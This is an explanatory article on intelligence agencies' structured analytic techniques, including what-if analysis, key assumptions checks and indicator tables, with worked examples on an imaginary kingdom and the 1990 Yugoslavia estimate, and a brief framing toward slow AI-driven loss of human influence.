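# What-if analysis and structured analytic techniques in intelligence work, and their use for slow AI-driven shifts in power

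## Why intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an intelligence analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. In what-if analysis, for example, the analyst assumes that an unlikely event has already happened and explains how it could have come about. Other techniques have the analyst list the premises behind a judgment, score evidence against several explanations at once, or write down in advance what to watch for. American agencies took up these methods in earnest after 2003, when inspectors in Iraq failed to find the weapons stockpiles the agencies had described. Allied services also teach them.

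### What analysts produce

An intelligence analyst takes reports from spies, intercepted messages, satellite images and public sources, and writes an assessment for someone who has to make a decision. Agencies call this assessment finished intelligence, to distinguish it from raw reports. It may be a paragraph on what happened overnight or a long estimate of where a country is heading. The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which presents the agencies' joint view. An agency's analytic line is the view it currently holds and reports on a question.

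Analysts mostly produce short items. Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard interviewed analysts across the US agencies for the research institute RAND and reported in 2008 that the vast majority of the work was current and tactical, closer to answering questions than to building deep understanding. Some interviewees approved because this was what policymakers wanted, but more regretted it.

Treverton and Gabbard also separate puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle already has an answer, which an analyst could find with the right information, such as a report from a better-placed spy or a sharper photograph. Their example is whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A mystery depends on future events, so no information could settle it. In 2002, how Iraq's neighbours would behave after its government fell was a mystery. Even a stolen document shows only what a leader intends today, and the leader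 may reconsider or other people may act first. The analyst can still set out what the outcome depends on and how likely each possibility looks.

### Mindsets and Heuer's programme

An analyst needs a mindset, a set of expectations about how a country or person works, to turn scattered reports into a judgment. Someone who has followed a government for ten years may believe that its army stays out of politics and that its president gives way under economic pressure. Such beliefs let the analyst get through a pile of reports in minutes, but they also determine which reports seem to matter, mostly without the analyst noticing. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a short training manual on structured techniques, opens with this problem and treats the limits of the human mind as a permanent difficulty of the job, along with the complexity of world events and gaps in the information.

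Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) became the agencies' standard account of how mindsets mislead analysts. Heuer, a CIA officer, reviewed the psychological literature on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information, chose the experiments that seemed relevant to intelligence work, and explained them in language analysts could follow. He wrote the chapters as internal articles between 1978 and 1986, so many of the ideas had circulated for well over a decade before the book came out. Above all, he asked analysts to examine how they reach their conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves.

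Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996, described the typical failure in his foreword to Heuer's book. Analysts start with plausible premises based on real expertise and reason correctly to a forecast that nearly everyone accepts. The forecast turns out badly wrong because one of the premises was false, although reviewers find no fault in the logic. The analysts had drawn that premise from their own model of the situation rather than from observation, and they already had information that should have made them doubt it.

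If that is how failures happen, collecting more information will not prevent them. MacEachin wrote that analysts tend to interpret each new report through the model they already hold instead of using it to test that model. Hiring more experts, which critics usually call for after a failure, will not prevent them either. Experts fall into the same traps, and the confidence that they and others place in their expertise can make the damage worse. MacEachin thought expertise was necessary but not sufficient. Since nobody can eliminate these mental traps, he wanted agencies both to train people to recognise them and to develop procedures that offset them.

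Earlier reformers had asked for better reasoning without supplying a procedure. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, tells this history through a few individuals in his introduction to the book. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to lead the board responsible for national estimates from 1950 to 1967, pictured analysis as a pyramid, with a wide base of facts, sides of sound assumptions and the most likely future at the tip. Kent knew that analysts' reasoning could go wrong, but he mostly urged them to commit to a judgment. Robert Gates, who headed the analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986, read almost every in-depth draft before publication and sent many back with comments on thin evidence and inconsistency. Standards rose quickly, but analysts had no guidelines for meeting them, and Davis recalls complaints that people were working without making progress. MacEachin then introduced common written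 standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for its working methods. A structured technique goes further than a standard because it gives the analyst a task to carry out, not only a quality to aim for.

### The biases the techniques target

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, names four chief biases in intelligence analysis. To see how they differ, suppose the question is whether a foreign government is hiding a chemical weapons programme.

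Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret information in ways that support an existing view, and to play down whatever does not fit. An analyst who believes the programme exists treats a guarded warehouse as evidence for it and an empty warehouse as evidence of a clean-up. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgments too close to the first important piece of information. If the first report put the stockpile at 500 tonnes, the analyst may lower the estimate only to 400 after seeing several much lower figures. Groupthink is a usually unconscious preference for consensus that leads group members to see dissent as an attempt to disrupt. The one person at the meeting who doubts that the programme exists stays quiet. Mirror imaging is the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as one's own leaders would in their place. The analyst reasons that a government with nothing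 to hide would admit inspectors, because the US government would.

### Three families of techniques

The CIA primer sorts its techniques into three families. As Artner and colleagues describe them, diagnostic techniques bring assumptions and arguments into the open, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and alternative scenarios. These are the ones that matter most here:

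| Family | Technique | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Key assumptions check | Lists the premises on which a judgment rests and asks of each whether it must be true |
| Diagnostic | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Scores each piece of evidence against several hypotheses in a table and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it |
| Diagnostic | Indicators | Chooses in advance observable events or trends whose appearance would suggest that a given scenario is unfolding |
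| Contrarian | What-if analysis | Assumes that an unlikely event has happened and explains how it could have come about |
| Contrarian | High-impact/low-probability analysis | Takes an unlikely event with grave consequences and works out what could set it off |
| Contrarian | Devil's advocacy | Builds the best available case against the analytic line |
| Imaginative | Brainstorming | Gathers ideas from a group before anyone judges them |
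| Imaginative | Red team analysis | Reasons about a problem as the foreign leader or group in question would |
| Imaginative | Alternative futures analysis | Combines the main uncertainties into several different scenarios |

The primer does not include the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its plan or judgment has failed and lists the reasons why, but later handbooks do. The families of techniques also overlap. What-if analysis is classed as contrarian, but it takes a good deal of imagination and normally ends in a list of indicators. The key assumptions check most directly addresses the failure that MacEachin described, in which a sound argument rests on a false premise.

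### Iraq and the 2004 reform act

In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a series of failures, "particularly in analytic tradecraft". A presidential commission reached a similar verdict in 2005, saying in terms much like Heuer's that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Treverton and Gabbard, who cite both findings in their study for RAND, add that bad reasoning was only part of the problem. What the United States had managed to collect and how far it could trust its sources were also at issue, and techniques for examining assumptions do little to protect analysts from a source who lies.

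According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, the estimate also expressed levels of confidence without explaining them, a fault that later rules would address. The university names the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the two events that led Congress to act.

Congress passed its reform in December 2004. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the law to the findings of the commissions on the 2001 attacks and on Iraq's weapons. But the Iraq commission delivered its final report after the law had passed, so the Senate's Iraq inquiry is more likely than that commission to have influenced the law.

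In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, the U.S. Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis", which the law equates with red-team analysis. This use of "red team" is wider than the primer's, since it covers any challenge to the information and conclusions in an intelligence product. Congress also told the director to have someone regularly review finished intelligence and check, among other things, whether analysts had separated the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and had included alternative analyses. Congress qualified both requirements with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and prescribed no particular method.

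The CIA's training school supplied the methods in the primer it issued in 2005. Over the next ten years, the techniques spread well beyond the CIA. Artner and colleagues cite a senior officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, who described training every new analyst in four of them. Marine Corps Intelligence worked with RAND on a set of 28 structured models and techniques for use on the battlefield. According to Artner and colleagues, the techniques appealed partly because each addressed a mental trap that people had already blamed for past failures. They also appealed because a reader who could follow the reasoning could dispute it.

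### What Directive 203 requires now

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the law into working rules in June 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203, and issued the current version in January 2015. That version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), does not mention structured analytic techniques by name. It requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but lets them choose the techniques.

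What the directive does specify is what a finished product should contain, and here the family resemblance is plain:

- **Assumptions.** Analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument hangs on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it proves wrong. A key assumptions check yields exactly this.
- **Alternatives.** They should identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses, above all where uncertainty is high or where an unlikely event could have a large effect. Analysis of competing hypotheses suits the first situation and what-if analysis the second.
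- **Indicators.** They should name, as appropriate, the developments that would change their judgment or make an alternative more or less likely.

Other rules deal with the wording that had caused trouble in 2002. Likelihood terms now have numerical ranges, so "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance. Analysts must explain the basis of their uncertainty, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also say whether a judgment differs from what the agency published before.

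An office can meet all of these requirements without ever filling in a table of hypotheses, because the directive requires the products of structured thinking but leaves the procedures optional. Filling in the table also doesn't guarantee a good assessment.

ODNI has made two technical amendments to the directive since 2015. One, which followed an August 2022 memorandum, strengthened the independence of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The other requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards, which Congress had demanded in December 2022. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), agency heads must certify each year whether all their analysts have completed the training, and the requirement expires after five years. In December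 2025 Congress added a yearly survey of intelligence staff on analytic objectivity and, in the same law, ended the yearly briefings it had received on the reviews of finished intelligence.

The standards have not changed. In July 2026, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list that the Federation of American Scientists maintains, still gave Directive 203 its 2015 date and showed no successor. A bill that the Senate's intelligence committee sent forward in August 2026 would write the directive into statute for products that draw on all types of intelligence, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Only Congress could then change those statutory requirements, whereas a director can rewrite the directive, as happened in 2015.

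### Two questions

Critics charge that structured techniques spread largely untested. Heuer and MacEachin explained persuasively why analysts fail, but their explanation does not guarantee that a given technique improves judgment. An analyst who lists assumptions, for example, may still misjudge which of them is weak.

The other question is whether the methods suit change that has no single event. Iraq's arsenal was a puzzle, with an answer somebody already knew. What-if analysis deals with mysteries, but it still starts from an event on a particular day, such as a coup or an invasion. Some of the changes people now worry about have no such day. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any takeover. An analyst running a what-if exercise on this would first have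 to decide exactly what to assume had happened.

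## What-if analysis, step by step

In a later handbook of structured techniques, Heuer and Randolph Pherson recommend what-if analysis when analysts or their readers firmly believe that an event will not happen and someone thinks they should consider it anyway. An office that already gives a coup even odds has little need for the method, because it is presumably watching for one. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021) reproduces long passages from the handbook.

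The core of the method is older than the name "what-if analysis." In *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer called the exercise "thinking backwards" and recommended it for unlikely events with very serious consequences, such as the overthrow of the Saudi monarchy.

### The procedure

In its primer, the CIA expanded Heuer's exercise into a series of steps. Take an imaginary oil-producing kingdom as the example.

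The analyst begins by writing down the analytic line, which here is that the king's family will still rule in five years. The line has to be definite, because a vague one such as "the kingdom faces challenges" fits almost any future and so cannot be tested.

Next, the analyst assumes that the unlikely event has happened. In the example of the kingdom, five years have passed and the monarchy is gone. The analyst has to define the event carefully, because "the monarchy has fallen" could mean that a cousin has replaced the king or that the country is now a republic, and the two have different causes. Gary Oleson, an engineer at the defence contractor TASC, applied what-if analysis to hidden threats against the United States. In *The Catastrophe Method* (2015), he calls defining the event the most important step and perhaps the hardest, and he illustrates it with power cuts. The 1965 blackout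 in the north-eastern United States covered a huge area but lasted at most twelve hours in any one place, so most people suffered little hardship. Many things could cause a blackout like that, but far fewer could keep a regional grid down for weeks while engineers tried to restore it. An analyst who assumes the longer blackout therefore has fewer threats to look for. In the kingdom, the assumed event is the end of the monarchy itself.

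The analyst then chooses triggering events, such as the king's death, a collapse in oil revenue or a lost war. A trigger gives the story a believable beginning but seldom explains the outcome, since most monarchies survive a king's death.

The chain of argument uses logic and evidence to explain how the trigger leads to the outcome. Suppose the king has never named an heir, and one branch of his family has a following in the army and another in the national guard. His death could then lead to a disputed succession, and the dispute could lead to fighting. The analyst should be able to support each link with something already known about the kingdom, such as reports on which officers owe their posts to which prince.

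Working backwards helps the analyst find gaps in the chain of events that can be missed when the story is told forwards. Starting from the fall of the monarchy, the analyst asks what must have happened six months or a year earlier to make it possible, then what must have happened before that, and so on back to the present. For example, "the guard seizes the capital" sounds complete until the analyst asks who was paying the guard in the months before. If the royal treasury pays the guard today, somebody else must have taken over the payroll before the seizure, and the analyst needs to add that step to the pathway.

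Analysts usually need to consider more than one pathway. The monarchy might also fall to crowds after a collapse in oil revenue, or to army officers after a defeat on the border. Oleson warns against settling on a single attractive scenario, and he also considers it useful to rule one out. For example, a ground-based laser might in theory disable satellites in the highest orbits, but building it would take so much money and so many people that American intelligence would almost certainly notice.

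For each surviving pathway, the analyst lists indicators that would suggest it has begun. Late wages in the national guard would point to the first pathway, and cuts in fuel subsidies to the second. Choosing good indicators takes skill. Oleson recommends also listing negative indicators, which are signs that a pathway is not developing.

The last two steps are to weigh the consequences, good and bad, and to keep checking the indicators. Oleson wants periodic reviews that rely as far as possible on data the agencies already hold, which keeps the cost low. Checking the indicators is probably the easiest step to neglect, because in most months none of the listed signs that the monarchy is falling will appear.

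### Why ask how instead of whether

An analyst who is asked whether the monarchy will fall can answer "almost certainly not" and stop there, but a question about how it fell needs a longer answer. Heuer wrote that analysts are often surprised to find a quite plausible route to an event they had thought unlikely. He also wrote that imagining themselves in the future keeps analysts from being anchored in the present.

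The change of question may also make disagreement easier. A junior analyst can describe the king's fall in detail without claiming that he is in danger, and so without contradicting the office. In passages that Sheen reproduces, Heuer and Pherson call what-if analysis a tactful way of suggesting to decision makers that they may be wrong. They admit that reframing exercises achieve little when people just go through the motions. Their remark that restating a question activates different synapses in the brain does little to support the method, because any new thought does that.

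The exercise sets aside the argument over likelihood only temporarily. Heuer's chapter includes a variant in which a perfect source, such as a crystal ball, has revealed that an assumption is false, and the analyst has to explain how that could be. If the analyst finds a plausible explanation, Heuer takes this as a sign that the assumption is open to some question. This seems to give the explanation too much weight, because a well-informed and inventive person can explain the failure of nearly any assumption about politics, weak or strong. The details of the explanation are more useful. If the only way to bring down the king involves four unlikely betrayals, that is evidence that he is secure.

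### Neighbouring techniques

People often confuse what-if analysis with high-impact/low-probability analysis, which also deals with unlikely events. According to the CIA, high-impact/low-probability analysis focuses on the consequences of an event, while what-if analysis takes the event's importance for granted and focuses on how it could happen. Heuer and Pherson say analysts use high-impact/low-probability analysis when recent, unexpected developments suggest that something long thought improbable may be becoming more likely. Analysts then project forward from those developments, which what-if analysis doesn't require. Oleson distinguishes the methods by the direction of reasoning, which runs forwards to consequences in high-impact/low-probability analysis and backwards to causes in what-if analysis.

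What-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis overlap a good deal in practice, since Heuer and Pherson's steps for the latter also include triggers, pathways and indicators. The most practical way to choose between them is by what prompted the analysis. If part of the kingdom's national guard mutinied last week, the office has a reason to warn its readers and should use high-impact/low-probability analysis to reason forward from the mutiny. If nothing has happened and the office is just very sure of its view, what-if analysis fits better.

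The pre-mortem comes from business, where the psychologist Gary Klein developed it for teams about to start a project. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein has team members imagine that the project has failed and say what went wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary review. He believes many projects fail because people keep their doubts to themselves during planning, and the exercise gives them permission to speak. Klein also says that imagining the failure improves foresight, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment he cites counted the reasons people gave without assessing their quality.

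Heuer and Pherson adapted the pre-mortem, originally used to test plans, to test judgments. A group holds one after reaching a conclusion but before serious drafting begins, usually in a single meeting of about two hours.

A pre-mortem assumes only that a judgement proved wrong and leaves open what happened instead. If the office ran one on its view that the royal family will survive, participants might suggest that there was a revolution, that a neighbour annexed the country, or that the office's best source on the family's unity was in the family's pay. Participants in a what-if exercise on the end of the monarchy would probably miss the corrupt source, because they would be looking for causes in the kingdom and not for mistakes in their own work. But they would produce a detailed sequence of events with indicators, whereas a two-hour pre-mortem produces only a list of reasons.

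### The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia

The CIA primer's example of what-if analysis comes from a real National Intelligence Estimate, written in October 1990. Yugoslavia was then a federation of six republics. Josip Broz Tito had held it together until his death in 1980, and the collective presidency that followed needed unanimous agreement, which it rarely reached. Slovenia and Croatia resented subsidising the poorer south. Income per head was about $12,600 in Slovenia and $1,500 in Kosovo. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had risen to power on Serbian nationalism. In the estimate, *Yugoslavia Transformed* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1990), the American agencies forecast that the federation would stop functioning within a year and would probably dissolve within two.

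The example is a box in the estimate headed "An Unlikely Outcome". The drafters rated Yugoslavia's chance of muddling through as very low, then described what its survival would look like. Serbs and Croats, remembering the killing of the Second World War and afraid of more, would agree on a loose confederation. The republics would keep their borders and recognise one another's sovereignty. They would share a foreign ministry, a seat at the United Nations, a central bank and a currency, and each could veto joint decisions. A joint general staff would plan and train in peacetime but command all the armed forces only in war. The drafters added that only the Serbs could make such a deal possible, and that among the Serbs it depended on Milošević.

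The box contains only some of the steps in the primer's procedure, which the CIA did not publish until fifteen years later. The drafters stated the analytic line, assumed the contrary event, and supplied a motive and a decisive actor. But they named no trigger, set out no stages, offered no second pathway and listed no indicators. A reader who wanted to know in March 1991 whether survival was becoming more likely would have found little in the box to check.

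The main forecast also did not come from a structured exercise, as far as the published history shows. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) reconstructs how the agencies wrote the estimate. Marten van Heuven, the senior intelligence officer for Europe, commissioned it in the spring of 1990 and visited Belgrade while a first draft was under way. That draft concluded that Yugoslavia would muddle through, because collapse was so dark a prospect that the people, and especially the army's officers, would not allow it. Van Heuven and the colleagues advising him had become convinced that the country was heading for a violent breakup, and he gave the job to a new drafter. His visit and that decision reversed the forecast. The discarded argument, that fear of catastrophe would hold the country together, closely resembles the motive in the box. The first drafter's forecast thus reappeared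 as the improbable alternative.

The forecast of breakup was correct. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and the old federation was gone by the following spring. The agencies were wrong about war. They had judged organised fighting between republics unlikely within two years, except in Kosovo, but it broke out in Slovenia and Croatia in the summer of 1991 and in Bosnia in April 1992.

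A what-if exercise on war would have been more useful than the one on survival. The drafters already had much of the pathway to war. In their most plausible scenario, Serbia would take disputed territory with the help of Serb minorities in other republics, driving people from their homes. They played this down largely because they expected an armed uprising by Kosovo's Albanians to tie up Serbia's forces. Treverton and Miles suggest that the agencies misjudged how quickly civil war would follow mainly because the uprising did not come in those years, which left Serbia with more military resources free than the agencies had supposed.

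Thinking backwards from a war in 1992 might have exposed the problem. For Serbia to be fighting in Croatia or Bosnia, it must have had troops to spare a year earlier, so Kosovo must have stayed fairly quiet. The Director of Central Intelligence's estimate contained evidence that this was plausible. Its drafters reported that the main Albanian movement had adopted non-violence, although they thought its patience was running out. This is much easier to see in hindsight. In 1990 the drafters had other reasons to doubt that Serbia would attack, including the risk that Bulgaria and Greece would intervene over Macedonia, and they could not tell which reason would prove wrong first.

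The estimate had no apparent effect on American policy. Senior officials were preparing for war with Iraq and watching the Soviet Union break up, and some told Treverton and Miles that the estimate had left them with nothing to do. James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, wished it had identified "pressure points". Another official thought the agencies should have followed the forecast of collapse with scenarios for managing it. That would have meant a what-if exercise on a third event, a peaceful separation. Van Heuven replied that the estimate would probably have lost its unanimous support if it had included such material. The choice of event therefore mattered a great deal, and the primer's procedure offers little guidance on choosing one beyond looking for outcomes too important to dismiss.

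The case is weak evidence that what-if analysis improves judgment. The improbable outcome did not occur, which is consistent with a very low probability but almost as consistent with one of 30 per cent. Nobody knows, also, what the agencies would have written without the box.

### From pathways to a probability

The 1990 drafters rated survival as very unlikely but did not show how they reached that judgment. The what-if procedure would not have helped them, since it has no step for estimating how likely a pathway is. The arithmetic is simple enough to add. For the imaginary kingdom, we can invent a probability for each step in a pathway, meaning the chance that it happens within the five years, given that the earlier steps have happened.

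| How the monarchy ends | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Princes fight over the throne | The king dies (0.5); the family cannot agree on an heir (0.6); the national guard backs the losing prince (0.5); the fighting destroys the monarchy (0.4) | 0.06 |
| Crowds drive the family out | Oil revenue collapses (0.3); mass protests reach the capital (0.4); soldiers refuse to fire and the family flees (0.5) | 0.06 |
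| Officers abolish the throne | The kingdom loses a border war (0.2); officers seize power (0.2) | 0.04 |

A pathway's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For the first pathway, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. If the analyst sorts the pathways by who finally removes the family, only one of them can occur, so their probabilities can be added, which gives 0.16, or about one in six. The analytic line still holds, because the family will probably still be in power in five years. But an analyst who had worked out only the first pathway would have put the probability of the family's removal at 0.06, well under half the total.

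Adding the pathways' probabilities is correct only when the pathways exclude one another. If they were independent and could occur together, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.96), or about 0.15. The difference is small here but grows as the probabilities rise. Omitting a pathway is usually a more serious problem. The sum covers only the pathways that analysts thought of, so it is a minimum even if the probability of every step is exactly right.

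The numbers will be imperfect. If the analyst has set each step of the first pathway 0.1 too high, the pathway's true probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.02. If each is 0.1 too low, it is about 0.13. Modest errors that all run in the same direction can therefore produce answers that differ fivefold. Writing the numbers down lets a colleague see which step affects the result most and dispute that estimate, though the uncertainty remains.

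People who don't multiply the probabilities tend to judge a pathway by how smoothly it reads. A story of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.35 (0.9 to the tenth power), yet a reader might well accept it because every step seems close to certain. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of his book, Heuer gave a shorter example in which three steps at 70 per cent each have a combined probability of a little over 34 per cent, and a fourth lowers it to 24 per cent. People often take something like an average instead and arrive at 70 per cent however many steps there are. Averaging also lets a plausible detail raise the apparent likelihood of the whole, although a scenario can never be more probable than its least probable step.

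Knowing the individual steps well does not seem to eliminate this overestimation. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience of separate events before asking how likely the events were to occur together. Their estimates tracked the true probabilities more closely but were still too high overall. A specialist who knows the royal family, the guard and the oil market equally well may therefore overestimate the probability of a scenario that needs all three to go wrong.

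Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. Ten steps at 0.7 each give less than 3 per cent, and a sceptic can make nearly any event look impossible by listing enough steps. The calculation is valid only if each step is necessary and its probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Soldiers who normally obey may be much more likely to disobey once protesters fill the capital and their own wages have stopped. An analyst who uses the figure for disobedience in normal times will greatly underestimate the probability of the pathway.

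The likelihood of an event also depends on the deadline. Heuer pointed out that an event with a 5 per cent chance of happening in the coming month may be quite likely over a year, and he added up the months to get 60 per cent. That is correct if each month, seen from today, has a 5 per cent chance of being the one in which the event occurs. If instead each month carries a 5 per cent risk given that the event hasn't happened yet, the yearly figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. In both cases, "unlikely at this time" is poor guidance for someone planning a year ahead.

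Analysts can also use estimates like these in the monitoring step. If the old king dies, the first step of the first pathway is complete, and the probabilities of the remaining three multiply to 0.12, twice the earlier figure, even with no sign of trouble in the national guard. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion primer of 2008 covers subjective probabilities and event trees, which lay out branching sequences of this kind. It presents them as separate techniques, however, so an analyst can complete every step of a what-if exercise without using either.

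## Key assumptions checks and indicator lists

Analysts use a key assumptions check to test the premises of their analytic line, and a what-if exercise to explore the opposite of that line without challenging it. A premise that looks weak can suggest which event to assume in a what-if exercise. Both methods also produce indicators to watch for, which analysts need to test because a sign that would appear whether or not the event was coming gives no warning.

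### The four steps of the check

The CIA considers the check most useful at the start of a project, but also suggests doing it before an office finalises a judgment or revisits an old one. Analysts first write the analytic line where everyone can see it. For the imaginary oil kingdom, the line is that the king's family will still rule in five years.

They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the analytic line to hold. The list might include the premises that the national guard will obey the king, that oil revenue will cover wages and subsidies, that the princes will settle the succession among themselves, and that most people like the king. Unstated premises are the hardest to list, since people who share a belief rarely think to mention it. For example, a check of the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia would have had to include the premise that Kosovo would keep Serbia's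 forces busy.

The third step is to challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. The CIA also suggests asking whether it was true in the past but is less so now. Suppose the office trusts the guard because it stood by the king in a crisis ten years ago, under a commander who has since retired. The premise may still be right, but the evidence for it predates the current commander.

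Finally, the analysts keep only the premises that must be true and consider what information would overturn them. They remove the king's popularity from the list, because an unpopular family with money and a loyal guard can rule for a long time. They keep the guard's obedience, so the office now has a reason to ask for reports on the new commanders.

A 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson gives a later version of the check, in which the group includes outsiders and sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Outsiders are useful in the second step because they don't share the office's habits. Scott Roberts tried giving that step to a language model in 2025, according to the online guide *Key Assumptions Check*. GPT-4 found about 30 assumptions of varying quality in a report on North Korean IT workers. Roberts had to give it the report in pieces, so it often missed supporting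 evidence for an assumption when that evidence was elsewhere in the document. Newer models can read a whole report at once, which should fix this problem.

To show why a key assumptions check matters, the CIA lists strategic assumptions that nobody challenged in time. Analysts assumed in 1941 that Japan would avoid all-out war, in 1950 that China would not cross the Yalu River into Korea, and in 1998 that India would not test a nuclear weapon. The list is limited evidence for the check's value because it contains only assumptions that failed. Analysts also relied on many that held, and a check that cast doubt on all of them equally would not have helped. The list's last example, the 2003 assumption that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, was closer to the agencies' conclusion than to a premise. To check it, analysts would have had to examine their underlying beliefs about Saddam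 Hussein's intentions.

### The Washington sniper

The CIA illustrates the key assumptions check with a criminal case. In October 2002 a sniper killed ten people in and around Washington, and the police first assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The CIA breaks this description into five assumptions and assesses each. The sniper turned out to be John Allen Muhammad, a Black army veteran who had a teenage accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

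| Assumption | The CIA's assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is a man | Highly likely but not certain | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others carries some risk | False |
| He has military training | Possible, but not enough to exclude untrained suspects | True |
| He is driving a white van | A credible witness, but over 70,000 white vans registered in the suburbs | False |

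The ratings did not separate the false assumptions from the true ones. The false assumption that the sniper was acting alone received the same rating as the true one that he was a man, and the assumption the CIA doubted most, that he had military training, was correct. The CIA wrote the example after the arrests, so real investigators would probably have done no better. They could have learned from the table that none of the five assumptions was safe enough to rule anyone out. They could still have used the description to prioritize thousands of tips, putting those about men in white vans first without dismissing the rest.

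Another reason the white van was weak evidence is that the area had so many white vans that a witness at almost any shooting could have seen one nearby, whether or not the sniper was inside.

### Linchpin analysis

Douglas MacEachin introduced a forerunner of the check, "linchpin analysis", in the CIA's analytic directorate in the 1990s. Davis (1999) recalls in *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA* that MacEachin spent weekends reading the directorate's published papers. He estimated that about a third of those meant to help policymakers offered no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third offered a flawed one.

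MacEachin asked analysts to identify the factors that would decide the outcome, which he called drivers, and to state their assumptions about those factors, which he called linchpins. In the kingdom, the guard's loyalty is a driver and "the guard will obey the king" is a linchpin. He chose these words because many CIA officers disliked academic terms such as "key variables" and "hypotheses". He also wanted analysts to pay more attention to alerting policymakers when changing circumstances made another scenario more likely. Indicators serve this purpose.

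In 1996 and 1997, nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers took a course that included these standards. Davis judged in early 1999 that much of the approach had survived, though he still saw poorly supported papers. The Iraq estimate, the failure that made structured techniques famous, came less than four years later. By then, many of the CIA's analysts had learned to spell out their assumptions. Teaching the method was not enough to prevent the failure, but this doesn't show that the method fails when analysts use it, since people often drop what they learned on a course.

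### What makes a good indicator

According to Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique.

An indicator is observable if somebody can realistically see it and report it. Somebody could see that the prince's units have moved to barracks near the capital, but not that the prince wants the throne. An indicator is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. One of the firm's own examples is a fall in reports of gang violence as a sign that a single gang now dominates an area. Its validity is doubtful, because violence also falls when the police drive the gangs out.

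An indicator is reliable if two observers of the same scene record the same thing. Descriptions such as "nervous" or "abnormal" are unreliable until someone defines them concretely, and Pherson Associates prefers measurable signs. A stable indicator keeps its meaning over time, so analysts can compare this year's reading with last year's.

A sign is unique if it points to only one explanation, and few single signs do. The firm's list for drug laboratories includes covered windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather and bulk purchases of acetone. Each has innocent explanations, but all of them together in one house are much harder to explain innocently. The firm therefore defines an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the thing they point to.

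### Scoring a country every quarter

Analysts often keep their indicators in a table and score them at regular intervals. An example from Pherson Associates covers political instability in an invented country, Zambria, over ten quarters from the start of 1984 to the middle of 1986. The table groups about two dozen indicators under headings such as economic factors, opposition activities and military attitudes. Each quarter, the analyst marks every indicator with one of five symbols, ranging from negligible to strong concern. Further rows give the prospects for a major change of regime or policy in the next six months and in six months to two years.

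The table lets a reader quickly see that concern about demonstrations, riots and strikes rose from negligible in early 1984 to near the top of the scale by late 1985, while concern about insurgent attacks hardly changed. The CIA, which uses a similar table in its primer, says that such a baseline can make disagreements between analysts less personal. Two colleagues who disagree about whether Zambria is "unstable" can look for the row on which they differ.

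The scores are useful only if they are well defined. For insurgencies, Pherson Associates defines each score in writing. Its scale for rebels' presence in a country runs from nearly all the fighters staying abroad except for cross-border raids to nearly all of them living inside the country, along with their headquarters and supply bases. Without such definitions, an analyst may score each quarter against the one before and mark "low concern" for years while conditions steadily worsen. The Defense Intelligence Agency recommends indicators for this problem, warning in its primer that analysts who cover the same subject for a long time may miss the significance of incremental changes.

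The table has no rule for turning two dozen scores into a forecast. An analyst who counts the dark symbols gives every row the same weight, although some indicators are much stronger evidence than others.

### Diagnostic value and Bayes' rule

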